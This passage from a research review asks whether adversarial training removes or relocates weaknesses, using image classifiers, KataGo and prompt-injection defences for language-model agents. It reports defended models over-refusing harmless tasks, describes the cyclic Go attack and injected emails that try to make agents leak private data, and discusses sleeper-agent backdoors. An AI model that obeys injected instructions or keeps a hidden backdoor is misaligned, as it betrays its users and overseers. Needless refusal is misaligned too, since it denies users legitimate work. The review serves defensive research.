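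Combining several defended policies would be closer to the specialist networks, but if their scores are averaged, one confidently wrong policy can outweigh the others. Suppose one agent resists pixel noise, another resists brightness changes, and both score "up" 1.0 higher than "down". If a brighter screen changes the first agent's lead to −3.0 and the second's to 0.9, the average is −1.05 and the combined policy chooses "down". Tramèr and Boneh warn that two classifiers, each robust to one type of perturbation, may together be robust to neither. Averaging worked for Saikia and colleagues on natural damage, but nobody had designed that damage to make one specialist confidently wrong.

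### What remains outside the training

Training against several kinds of perturbation does not cover combinations of them. Tramèr and Boneh attacked their jointly trained networks with mixtures, such as half the allowed rotation plus half the allowed pixel change. Accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST when the attacker could mix kinds instead of having to choose one.

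Completely different attacks do far more damage. In *MultiRobustBench*, Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 networks, some of them trained on several norms, against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. They divided each network's accuracy by that of a network trained directly on the same attack, so that an attack no network could withstand would not count against a defence. The best defence averaged 67.8% of the specialised networks' accuracy across all the attacks. On its worst attack, no defence reached more than 3.3% of the specialised network's accuracy, which is well below random guessing on ten classes.

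More recent tests also show a large gap between average and worst-case accuracy. Across ten defended networks, *Auto-ART* reports that accuracy averaged over several norms was 12.3 points lower than under ℓ∞ attacks alone, and accuracy on the worst norm was 23.5 points lower.

These low scores do not show that the training moved a weakness, since an undefended network might do just as badly. Two other results come closer to showing it. As Dai and colleagues trained a network against changes that LPIPS rates as small, its worst-case robustness improved for every attack type except elastic deformation, where it declined. In the bandit study, the researchers added groups of semantic attacks to the training one at a time. Adding edge, fog and texture attacks slightly lowered accuracy against a group not yet in the training. Accuracy against that group improved clearly once the training included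 it, while accuracy under ℓp attacks fell slightly as the researchers added more attacks. Both results come from comparing a network with an earlier or more narrowly trained version, not with an undefended one.

Training against many kinds of perturbation therefore removes much of an agent's sensitivity to those kinds and to closely related ones. It mostly leaves in place the weaknesses it wasn't trained against, and occasionally makes one somewhat worse. Developers can keep adding each new attack to the training, as developers of Go programs have done, but every addition competes with the earlier ones.

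Whether training on many kinds of perturbation reduces clean performance depends on the kinds used. Varied natural changes did not reduce it in the AutoAugment experiment. Training on many attacks lowers it compared with standard training, but not necessarily compared with training on one attack. The bandit-trained network had a clean accuracy of 85.3% on CIFAR-10, above the 82.9% of the ℓ∞-defended network it started from, though about ten points below what standard training usually achieves. The three networks with the best worst-case scores in Dai and colleagues' benchmark had the lowest clean accuracy of all 16, at about 72%, and still failed almost completely on their worst attack.

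## Go programs retrained against their attackers

Developers who add each new attack to an agent's training hope that attackers will eventually run out of new ones. The Go program KataGo has been a test of this since 2022. Researchers trained opponents to beat it, its developer retrained it against those opponents, and researchers then trained new ones to beat the retrained version. The input features are patterns of stones on the board, which an attacker can influence only by making legal moves, so KataGo always receives the true position.

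Go should be a favourable setting for a defence. The best programs play far better than any human, and an attacker has only a limited set of moves each turn. The game also doesn't force a trade-off between resisting different attacks, because a perfect player would resist them all. Tramèr and Boneh proved that resisting every attack is impossible in their artificial task.

### A ring of stones

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually of 19 by 19 lines. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the opponent captures the group by filling the last empty point next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins. Much of the skill is judging which groups are safe from capture.

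KataGo evaluates positions with a neural network that proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning. The network learned by playing against itself. Before each move, KataGo searches ahead by following promising sequences of moves and evaluating the resulting positions. Each step of this search is called a visit, so the number of visits per move measures how much KataGo searches.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2023) describes what became known as the cyclic attack. The attacker leaves a small group of stones in an area that KataGo dominates. KataGo surrounds the group with stones that join into a ring, and the attacker slowly surrounds the ring from the outside. KataGo could escape by capturing the stones inside, as an amateur would, but it fails to detect the danger and plays elsewhere. The attacker then fills the last empty point and captures the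 whole ring, which usually decides the game.

The website *Adversarial policies in Go* describes one game in which the encirclement took more than 100 moves. In such games, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. KataGo's creator, David Wu, has suggested that programs of this type struggle to judge groups that loop round and connect to themselves, a shape that rarely occurs in normal play.

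The attacker beat KataGo in 97% of games at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. The attacker still won 72% of games at ten million visits, which take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. The same attacker loses to amateurs, so it must be beating KataGo by exploiting a specific weakness, not by being better at Go.

### Training an attacker against one victim

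Wang and colleagues trained their attacker using a method they call victim-play. The attacker plays many games against a frozen copy of the program under attack (the victim) and learns only from its own moves. When it searches ahead, it uses the victim's network to predict the victim's replies. It starts against weak versions of the victim, such as early networks or ones with little search, and moves on to stronger versions once it wins often enough. Every attack made this way is adaptive. The attacker must be able to run the victim's network but never uses its gradients, so a defence cannot succeed just by masking those gradients.

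Gleave and colleagues introduced this kind of attack in 2020 on simulated humanoids, and they also retrained an agent against adversarial opponents before the Go work. Those humanoids performed below human level, so it was unclear whether more capable agents would be as easy to exploit.

Before finding the cyclic attack, Wang and colleagues trained an attacker that got KataGo to pass too soon, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules in use. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13% as much compute as KataGo's. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while play could still change the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 test games. They trained a new attacker against the patched program, and it learned the cyclic attack.

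The weakness to rings existed before the patch. The new attacker won 95.7% of games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits and 97.3% against the original. It found the weakness only after the patch had closed off an easier way to win, so testing only the patched program would make the weakness seem to have moved.

### Training on known positions

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a per cent. By May 2023, the original attacker lost all 50 of its test games against a retrained network that used only 32 visits. After Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47% of games against the network at 4,096 visits, still by capturing a ring.

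In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) went on to attack later networks and added two defences of their own. The table gives the main results, including those of Wang and colleagues. The last column compares the computing used to train the attacker, including any earlier attacker it started from, with that used to train the victim.

| Victim | Attacker | Victim's visits | Attacker's wins | Attacker's computing |
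|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, undefended | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Original, trained further | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Second cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Second cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Large-ring cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Large-ring cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
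| After nine rounds | Ninth-round cyclic | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth-round cyclic | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Separately trained cyclic | 512 | 81% | 5% |

The gift attack is the only one in the table that does not use a ring. KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones, apparently expecting to capture one back. But recapturing would repeat an earlier position, which the rules forbid, and the lost turn lets the attacker rescue a group that had seemed dead. The mistake is odd because the network's input marks the moves this rule forbids. Giving up the stones would not have helped KataGo even if the recapture had been legal.

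In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from the gift attacker and the second cyclic attacker to its training. By May, the gift attacker's win rate had fallen from 91% to zero at 512 visits, and the second cyclic attacker's had fallen from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained another attacker, which builds a longer, larger ring and beat the May network in most games even at 65,536 visits.

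### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developer kept the number of adversarial positions small to preserve the program's ordinary strength. Tseng and colleagues tested a more intensive defence by alternating between training the victim and training the attacker. In each round, the victim played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The attacker then trained against the improved victim, starting from its previous version.

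At 256 visits, the victim soon won more than 95% of its games against the attacker it was training with. It usually beat the attackers from earlier rounds too, though it seldom won every game. Defending against a known attacker also takes relatively little compute. Over nine rounds, training the victims took 282 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor), while training the attackers took 5,114, about 18 times as much.

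In all or nearly all rounds, the next attacker still beat the retrained network. All nine attackers used rings, but the stones inside the ring changed. The second attacker built a very large inner group, those of the middle rounds built small ones, and the ninth built a compact diamond. A person who knows how to defend against one version of the attack can defend against them all, by capturing the inner group before losing the ring. The network seems to have learned to recognise particular rings without learning what makes a ring vulnerable.

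Three of the nine attackers, from rounds five, six and eight, did poorly against their own victims when those victims used 16 or more visits. The ninth attacker beat all of those victims, so the earlier attackers had probably become stuck during training. Without the ninth attacker, the victims might have looked robust.

As a further check, Tseng and colleagues trained two attackers against the final victim without using any of the intermediate victims, and both still captured rings. One learned to build rings with many of its own stones left open to capture, and won 81% of games at 512 visits. The other often passed its first few turns, and won 91%.

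The nine rounds also made the victim somewhat weaker in ordinary play. At 4,096 visits, it lost 66% of its games against the undefended network, a gap of about 107 Elo points, though it was still far stronger than any human.

### Whether the type of network is to blame

KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points and passes it across the board layer by layer. Wu suggested that such a network may learn to judge groups by a local rule that fails on large ones. If so, a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly, might do better.

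Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program from scratch by self-play, without any adversarial training. At 65,536 visits, it played at about the level of a top professional and won two of three games against professionals. But at the same setting, it lost 78% of games to an attacker they had produced by further training the original cyclic attacker.

Tseng and colleagues isolated the error on an 11 by 11 board, using a position with a ring in which Black was winning. With 512 visits, the transformer estimated White's chance of victory at 79.9%. When they changed a single stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%, close to the truth. Because the board is so small, the distance between the stones is unlikely to explain the error.

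As a control, they also trained a convolutional network in the same way. The attacker trained against the transformer easily beat this network as well, and both networks became more vulnerable to the original attacker as they got better at ordinary Go. Neither network had trained against attacks, so self-play alone can produce this weakness and make it worse.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports a more encouraging result for a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. Ju and colleagues trained it and a convolutional network of the same depth on games between strong human players, then had both continue games in which the original attacker had already set up a ring. The attacker succeeded in 70.4% of games against the convolutional network and 23.9% against the mixed one, so the mixed design evidently evaluates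 these rings better. But they did not train a new attacker against it, and a new one might do much better than the original. Against Tseng and colleagues' transformer, the original attacker won only 2.5% of games at 512 visits, but further training produced an attacker that won most games at far deeper search.

### Did the weakness move, or was it there before?

A commenter on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, a summary of Wang and colleagues' work, guessed that retraining KataGo might just move the vulnerability around, "like squeezing a balloon". If so, the new attackers should do worse against the undefended network than against the retrained one. Tseng and colleagues tested this indirectly by playing their attackers against many victims.

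Most of the evidence suggests that the cyclic attacks exploit an old weakness. The ninth-round attacker beat every victim in its series, including the undefended 2022 KataGo that began it. An attacker that could beat the victim of one round could also beat the victims of all earlier rounds. The second cyclic attacker, trained outside the series against KataGo's December 2023 network, shows the same pattern. It did best against the undefended network, and the victims resisted it better over the first four rounds. The final victim lost only 5% of games to it, though nine rounds of training had still not eliminated the weakness.

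Old skills inherited from the original attacker seem unlikely to fully explain how the ninth-round attacker beat the undefended network. The games from each round had dropped out of the attacker's training data by the end of the next, and its style had changed. It also won 36% of games at 4,096 visits against the December 2023 network, which it had never trained against. That network had gone through a different defence, so the two defences had left much the same weakness.

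The large-ring attacker's results are harder to interpret. At 65,536 visits, it won 56% of games against the May 2024 network but only 35% against the December 2023 network, which had less adversarial training. The extra training may have made KataGo more vulnerable to large rings, but the gap could also arise because the attacker trained against the May network, and an attacker usually does best against the victim it trained on. The attacker also beat earlier networks of the same design. The first of these appeared in March 2023, after KataGo's adversarial training had begun, so they cannot serve as undefended controls.

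On scores alone, the gift attack fits the definition of relocation better than any other result in Go. The gift attacker won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, but none against the undefended KataGo of 2022, even when KataGo used only four visits.

A simpler possible explanation, however, is that the attacker learned to lead one particular network into positions that other networks would also misjudge, but didn't learn to lead the others there. After Tseng and colleagues disclosed the attack, KataGo's developer examined older networks and found that they also misjudged the positions it produces.

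A program can win most of its games against an attacker and still have the weakness that the attacker exploits. The original cyclic attacker won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs on which it had not trained, yet human players have used the cyclic attack to beat both. A commenter on the same summary, an experienced Go player, explains that these programs misjudge the same final positions but choose differently among moves that look almost equally good along the way. An attacker that has memorised one program's habits will therefore often fail against another program with the same weakness.

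It therefore remains unclear whether adversarial training moved an existing weakness to the gift attack or never covered that attack, though a gap in coverage seems more likely. Tseng and colleagues don't say whether the older networks that the developer examined dated from before the adversarial training, or how far off their evaluations of the positions were. The undefended network of 2022 also had a different design and less self-play training, and either difference could affect how it evaluates positions. Wang and colleagues found that attackers could fail to transfer between early and late versions of KataGo even when neither had been retrained against attacks. Training a new attacker against an undefended network with the December network's design and amount of training would give a much clearer answer.

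The most effective attack did change from round to round, much as the worst direction did in Korkmaz's sensitivity maps. In Go, the comparison with earlier victims also shows whether the older networks were already vulnerable to the new attacks, and it is mostly evidence against the idea that retraining moved the weakness.

### What the retraining achieved

An attack that still works may have become harder to find or less reliable. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the team behind the later experiments, emphasises that the new attackers needed more computing than those targeting an undefended KataGo. The ninth-round attacker took 7,337 GPU-days in all, compared with 2,223 for the original.

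An attacker that builds on earlier work can need much less additional compute. The large-ring attacker took 3,671 GPU-days in total, but it started from the attacker of May 2023 and needed only 293 more. The second cyclic attacker needed 1,098 additional GPU-days against the December network, even though that network had less adversarial training. Tseng and colleagues attribute the difference to a slower training schedule and bad luck, so the compute used for one attack is an unreliable measure of a network's robustness.

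The protection was clearest when the victim searched deeply. The two attackers trained separately against the nine-round victim won 81% and 91% of games at 512 visits but only 4% and 5% at 4,096. The original attacker, by contrast, had kept most of its success against undefended KataGo even at ten million visits. The gift attack was also much less effective above about 1,000 visits. It works only if KataGo searches far enough ahead to favor the exchange but not far enough to find its outcome, and more search makes that less likely.

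The defence did little to delay attackers when the victim searched less. After about 500 GPU-days, one of the separately trained attackers was winning more than 60% of games against the nine-round victim at 256 visits, sooner than the original attacker had learned to exploit undefended KataGo. The ninth-round attacker won 42% of games at 65,536 visits although it had never trained against more than 512, so the victim still had a serious weakness under deep search that the other attackers had not found. A stalled attacker may also improve with more training, since the original one made little progress for hundreds of GPU-days before it suddenly began to win.

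People could also still use some of the attacks. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the large-ring attacker's games and beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt, without help from a computer. He managed the gift attack only at one visit, and failed at 256 and 512.

Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal signals for two positions that differed by one stone, one with a ring and one without. The signals differed mainly in a few channels of one layer. Adversarial training had altered those channels in much the same way as breaking the ring did. The training therefore seems to have changed a relevant part of the network, but later attackers found rings that the correction did not cover.

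### Beyond one attacker at a time

Tseng and colleagues suggest finding ways to train attackers with less compute, so that a defence can learn from many more of them. Another option is to train a program against a varied population of opponents instead of mainly against itself, in the hope that it will meet strategies that beat it before an attacker finds them. Population training has had mixed results in a fighting game. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that two such methods, league training and policy-space response oracles, produced agents that were mostly harder to exploit than one trained by a single-player method. However, an attacker trained against each of them still learned to win more than half its games, and human players could beat them fairly consistently with simple tactics such as a defensive posture and well-timed low kicks.

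AI Sensei, a service that analyses Go games, says in its announcement *Transformers are here* that KataGo's new transformer networks misread complicated fights less often. Tseng and colleagues had tested a transformer with only 16 layers and did not rule out that a much deeper one would solve the cyclic problem. Nobody appears to have published a test of newly trained attackers against KataGo's transformers, so it is unknown whether the improvement extends to rings.

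## Language-model agents trained to resist hostile text

An agent built on a language model is more exposed to attackers than KataGo, because it reads emails, web pages and files written by strangers, and any of them may contain an instruction meant for the agent. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) study this attack, called indirect prompt injection, in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*. For example, a user might ask the agent to summarise the latest email, and text in that email might tell it to forward the user's private messages to the attacker. The attack can work because the model receives the request and the email as one stream of text and does not reliably tell instructions from data.

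The perturbation here is the text that the attacker adds. No norm limits its size, but it should still leave the right action unchanged. An instruction in an email should therefore not alter what the agent does, though facts in the email may. For example, a user might ask for new running shoes if the last pair is rated below 4.0, and the agent must then look up the rating and act on it. A defence that made the agent ignore all untrusted text would make it useless for such tasks.

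Most training against injection starts from ordinary requests that come with data, such as a document to summarise. Developers insert an unrelated request into the data and train the model to answer only the user. StruQ, an early method, also marks which part of the input is untrusted. SecAlign adds training that teaches the model to prefer an answer that follows the user's request over one that follows the inserted request. Its successor, Meta-SecAlign, applies the same idea to larger models. All three train on injections that people or simple programs wrote in advance.

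### Old attacks and new ones

Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 on much more varied attacks. Shi and colleagues used automated attackers to produce thousands of successful injections, paired them with responses that carried out the user's request, and fine-tuned the model on the pairs. They also used reinforcement learning. They included attacks through an email tool in the training but left out the calendar tool, so they could test the model on a tool it had not trained with.

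On a fixed set of 1,799 prompts with injections designed against Gemini 2.0, the attack success rate (the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wants) was 92% for Gemini 2.0 and 18% for Gemini 2.5. The prompts involved five tools absent from the adversarial training.

Shi and colleagues then ran attacks designed to target Gemini 2.5 itself. Two of them, TAP and Actor-Critic, use a language model to write and revise the injection in ordinary language, while Beam Search adds random-looking strings. The table gives success rates for stealing a passport number from the conversation.

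| Attack | Email tool: Gemini 2.0 | Email tool: Gemini 2.5 | Calendar tool: Gemini 2.0 | Calendar tool: Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

All six attack success rates fell, by an average of 47 percentage points, so these results don't suggest that weaknesses moved. But four of the six were already above 96% for Gemini 2.0 and had little room to rise, a problem that also affected Korkmaz's main table for Atari agents. TAP's success rate with the calendar tool barely changed, so that weakness is a coverage gap.

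The calendar results also show that testing with a single attack can be misleading. Beam Search never succeeded against Gemini 2.5 in that scenario, but TAP succeeded 94.6% of the time. Shi and colleagues saw a related problem when they tested eight other defences on Gemini 2.0. In 8 of 24 comparisons, injections designed against the undefended model worked better than those designed against the defended one. The researchers suspect an effect like gradient masking.

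Gemini 2.5 is more capable than Gemini 2.0, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of adversarial training. Shi and colleagues found that models that follow instructions better are sometimes easier to attack, and they think this partly offset the benefit of the training. The training may therefore have helped more than the table shows.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found an even larger gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. They adapted their attacks to each of twelve published defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Meta-SecAlign's developers had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks with injected instructions, but Nasr and colleagues reached 96%. Their attack on StruQ succeeded in every case they tried.

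These results alone can't show whether Meta-SecAlign moved a weakness or left it in place, because they lack a comparison with an undefended model. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison for the openly available Qwen3.6-27B. Meta-SecAlign training cut the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attacks from 26.9% to 2.2%, but an adaptive attack with up to 800 attempts per task still succeeded 78.8% of the time, compared with 81.3% without the defence. This is a coverage gap, since the model learned to resist familiar injections but remained almost as vulnerable to new ones.

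Even adaptive attack programs can miss weaknesses that people find. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the participants collectively broke every one, while an automated search broke 69%.

### Searching for attacks during training

Nasr and colleagues compare StruQ and Meta-SecAlign to early defences that trained image classifiers on weak or precomputed perturbations and failed against stronger ones. Image classifiers became meaningfully robust only when developers searched for new perturbations during training, as Mądry and colleagues did. Chen and colleagues have since applied that approach to prompt injection. For each training example, one language model proposes injections, the model in training responds, and another model scores the responses. The model in training then trains on the most effective injection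 found in up to 240 attempts.

They also change the loss. Let y₊ be the good answer and y₋ the bad one, and let R be the logarithm of how many times more probable a model finds y₊ than y₋. The loss is

loss = −log σ( β [ R(trained model, injected input) − R(undefended model, reference input) ] )

where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)) and β = 0.1. Meta-SecAlign uses the injected input as the reference input, so it rewards the model for preferring the good answer more strongly than the undefended model did under attack. SecPO uses the clean input, where the undefended model already behaves well.

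Suppose R for the undefended model is −20 on the injected input and 80 on the clean one, and training has raised R to 40 on the injected input. Meta-SecAlign's loss is then −log σ(6), or about 0.002, so further training on this example can barely reduce it. SecPO's loss is −log σ(−4), or about 4, so training keeps pushing the model towards the good answer.

The table gives success rates for adaptive attacks. Chen and colleagues used different attack algorithms in these tests from the one used in training.

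| Model and attack | Undefended | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Genetic | 100% | 89.1% | 12.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TAP | 100% | 84.6% | 12.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PISmith | 98.7% | 95.1% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B on AgentDojo, Genetic | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |

On Llama, combining Meta-SecAlign's loss with the stronger training attacks reduced the Genetic attack's success rate to 29.2%, and switching to SecPO's loss produced the rest of the drop. Average scores on six benchmarks of ordinary ability stayed about the same. This is the clearest case of partial removal among the language-model studies because it includes matched undefended models for comparison.

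The held-out attacks still resemble the training attack, because in each of them a language model writes persuasive text. Attacks that write instructions on images differ more from the training, which used only text. Three such attacks succeeded between 80% and 100% of the time against undefended Qwen and never against the SecPO version. With Meta-SecAlign, the success rate stayed at 100% for one attack, fell from 96% to 77% for another, and rose from 80% to 92% for the third. That rise would count as relocation, but one increase among three tests is weak evidence.

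Chen and colleagues examined 147 attacks that still worked on the SecPO version of Qwen. Many presented an unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's task. Of the 147 attacks, 140 came from DTaP, a benchmark of realistic agent tasks. In 75 of those 140, the agent also completed the user's task, so a user who checked only the result might not notice anything wrong.

### Harmless text that defended models mishandle

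Attack success rates do not measure how a defended model treats harmless text. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) used only harmless prompts to test Llama 3 and Mistral models trained with StruQ or SecAlign. They suspected that the models had learned to reject harmless text with surface features of an attack: a late position in the prompt, words common in attacks or an unfamiliar topic.

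To test the effect of position, they put two unrelated exam questions in one prompt. The table gives the share of questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, for which they could extract no valid answer. They call this the refusal rate, but it also includes empty or badly formatted responses.

| Defended model | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 with StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
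| Llama 3 with SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral with StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

The undefended models left at most 4% of the MMLU questions unanswered, but they received each question in a separate prompt. The comparison with the defended models therefore mixes the effect of the defence with the effect of asking two questions at once. For the Llama models, Li and colleagues also put the second question in the part of the prompt reserved for untrusted data, where the defence trains the model not to follow instructions. These models may have been doing what they were trained to do, although the system message asked for both answers.

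Mistral received both questions in an ordinary user message, so its failures are harder to excuse. Li and colleagues also ran a matched test on it, with 173 prompts of five questions each. The undefended model kept answering throughout, while the share of questions answered by the StruQ version dropped sharply from the second question onwards. The training had moved the model's weakness, because a harmless earlier question was now enough to disrupt it.

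The evidence on trigger words is weaker. Li and colleagues asked the models to judge whether prompts were injections instead of answering them. On 113 harmless prompts that each contained three words common in attacks, undefended Llama raised 8 false alarms, the StruQ version 14 and the SecAlign version 18. For Mistral, the numbers were 3, 17 and 0, but the StruQ version also raised false alarms on 11% of ordinary harmless prompts, so the trigger words account for only part of its 17. The paper's claim that trigger words raise false refusals by 40 to 50 percentage points holds for two filters that screen prompts before they reach a model, not for the fine-tuned models.

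Li and colleagues also tested the filters on the same prompts with the trigger words removed. One filter's false alarms fell from 53.9% to 23.8%, so it was reacting to the words. Another's fell only from 87.6% to 86.7%, because it rejected nearly everything. Li and colleagues say that inserting unrelated technical words had no comparable effect, but they give no figures for this control.

The claim about unfamiliar topics has almost no independent support. It rests on average accuracy over three exams, with no comparison between familiar and unfamiliar topics. Five of the six averages match those from the position experiment to within rounding, although the paper describes the topic test as using single questions. The drop in accuracy may therefore be the same position effect reported a second time.

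*Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on both points. It compares Llama-3.3-70B with its Meta-SecAlign version on the same prompts, with all the text marked as trusted. Some prompts contain only the question, while others first give worked examples to show the model what is wanted. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

| Test | Undefended | Meta-SecAlign |
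|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, no examples | 93.0% | 92.2% |
| GSM8K, one example | 93.7% | 2.0% |
| GSM8K, eight examples | 95.7% | 68.0% |
| MMLU, no examples | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| MMLU, five examples | 82.8% | 28.4% |

The defended model did as well as the undefended one on MMLU's 57 subjects when the prompt contained no examples, which is evidence against a general problem with unfamiliar topics. But its accuracy fell sharply when one example came before a GSM8K problem. Shilov and colleagues read the responses and found that the model often answered an example instead of the final question.

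This is a full case of relocation, because Meta-SecAlign cut the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attacks on the same model from 23.1% to 2.1% but made the model far more sensitive to a harmless addition that the undefended model handled easily. The effect was smaller when Shilov and colleagues trained another model, GPT-OSS-20B, with the same recipe. With one example, its GSM8K accuracy was 70.9%, compared with 93.6% for the undefended version.

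The cause may be the training data, which contain single requests with an extra instruction in the accompanying data. A model can do well on these examples by learning to answer the first request and ignore later ones. This shortcut gives the right answer throughout training, much as a background of water can predict the label "boat", but it fails when a prompt contains several legitimate requests.

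An ordinary user could run into this weakness by pasting in several exercises or continuing a conversation. In tests with three unrelated requests in successive turns, undefended Llama completed 97% to 100% of them. When untrusted data accompanied the second request, the Meta-SecAlign version completed that request only 43% of the time. In one conversation it gave a pad thai recipe, then returned to it when the user next asked about feeding cookies to mice. An attacker might use the same weakness to stop an agent from doing its work, perhaps with text that a filter would not recognise as an attack, but neither study tested this.

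Meta-SecAlign also made one kind of injection more successful. In LLMail, a benchmark in which the user asks only for a summary of some emails, attacks succeeded 2.1% of the time against undefended Llama and 12.7% of the time against the defended version. The defended model still tried to use a tool in about 30% of its responses, and it sometimes filled in details from the attacker's email. The training moved a weakness here too, though not across all tasks, since Meta-SecAlign lowered attack success on the other three agent benchmarks.

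### A defence with less room for shortcuts

Shilov and colleagues do not consider such failures inevitable. Their own defence, Heads of Security, used the same preference data as SecAlign but largely avoided them. It leaves the model's weights unchanged and adjusts its attention heads, the components that decide how much each piece of text influences the processing of another. If a head gives text j an attention weight aⱼ, a learned gate sⱼ between 0 and 1 changes it to

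new aⱼ = sⱼaⱼ / Σ over k of sₖaₖ

If an attention head divides its attention equally between the user's request and an injected one, gates of 0.9 and 0.1 change the shares to 90% and 10%. The gates depend on whether the text is trusted, not on where it appears, so they cannot directly encode a rule such as "ignore the second question". For Llama, the method trains 46,080 parameters, compared with 349 million for SecAlign.

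With this defence, Llama scored 93.2% on GSM8K with one example. The most successful black-box attacker in the comparison, which sees only the model's responses, succeeded 1% of the time, compared with 82% against Meta-SecAlign and 99% against the undefended model. On GPT-OSS-20B, an attack with full access to the network still reached 50% success, but needed about three times as much computation as without the defence.

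The defence also has drawbacks. Llama's success rate on the harmless tasks in AgentDyn, where agents often have to change their plans in response to what they read, fell from 33.7% to 18.3%. When asked to flag injected instructions, GPT-OSS-20B flagged 11.0% of them without the defence and 3.1% with it. An agent that ignores an attack without reporting it protects the user from that attack but doesn't warn them that someone attempted it.

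### Backdoors that survived training

Concern that adversarial training might hide a language model's faults predates most of these studies. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues reported on "sleeper agents", models they had trained to misbehave when a particular trigger appeared in the input. This hidden behaviour is called a backdoor. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors could survive adversarial training, which sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better.

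Adversarial training in this setting can leave a model's backdoor in place. If training penalises the bad behaviour only on inputs that resemble the trigger, the model may drop the behaviour entirely or learn to limit it to the exact trigger. Tests that omit the trigger give the same results in both cases, so a surviving backdoor can appear to have been removed. Because the model already responded to the trigger before this training, the surviving backdoor is an existing weakness that the training didn't cover.

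*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) reports more success with perturbations to the model's internal signals. Developers can use the method without knowing the trigger, as long as they know roughly what the bad behaviour looks like. It was very successful at removing the backdoor in every case tested, and there was no substantial evidence that it harmed performance when the trigger was absent. The tested models had keyword triggers implanted during training on human feedback and were different from Hubinger and colleagues' sleeper agents, so the result shows that removal is possible but not that the method would have worked on the sleeper agents.

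### Injection tests in 2026 system cards

AI companies report injection tests in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. In its card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the model's biggest improvement in agent safety over Opus 4.8 was in resistance to injection. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, and in a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% to 2.0%.

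Results for earlier models varied with the setting. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Additional safeguards reduced the 78.6% only to 57.1%. Safeguards helped much more with Opus 4.8 in a browser, where they cut the success rate from 31.5% to 0.5%, according to VentureBeat. A low rate for a finished product may therefore be due more to the surrounding safeguards than to the model's training.

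Tests also differ in whether they include held-out attacks. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks, made through the model's connections to outside services. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used GPT-Red, an attacking model that learned through self-play and can therefore produce attacks outside a fixed list. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives an average success rate of 3.77% for instructions hidden in material that the Sol version processed. GPT-Red's attacks count as held-out only if OpenAI did not train GPT-5.6 on similar ones.

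These comparisons are between successive models, or between one model with and without safeguards, and none includes a matched model without adversarial training, so they can't show whether a weakness disappeared or moved. Opus 5 may have become too cautious with harmless tasks. Chen and colleagues found that it completed 70.0% of AgentDyn's harmless tasks, compared with 83.3% for GPT-5.5, and that excessive refusals contributed substantially to its lower score. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the injection training caused the refusals, because that would require a version of Opus 5 without that training.

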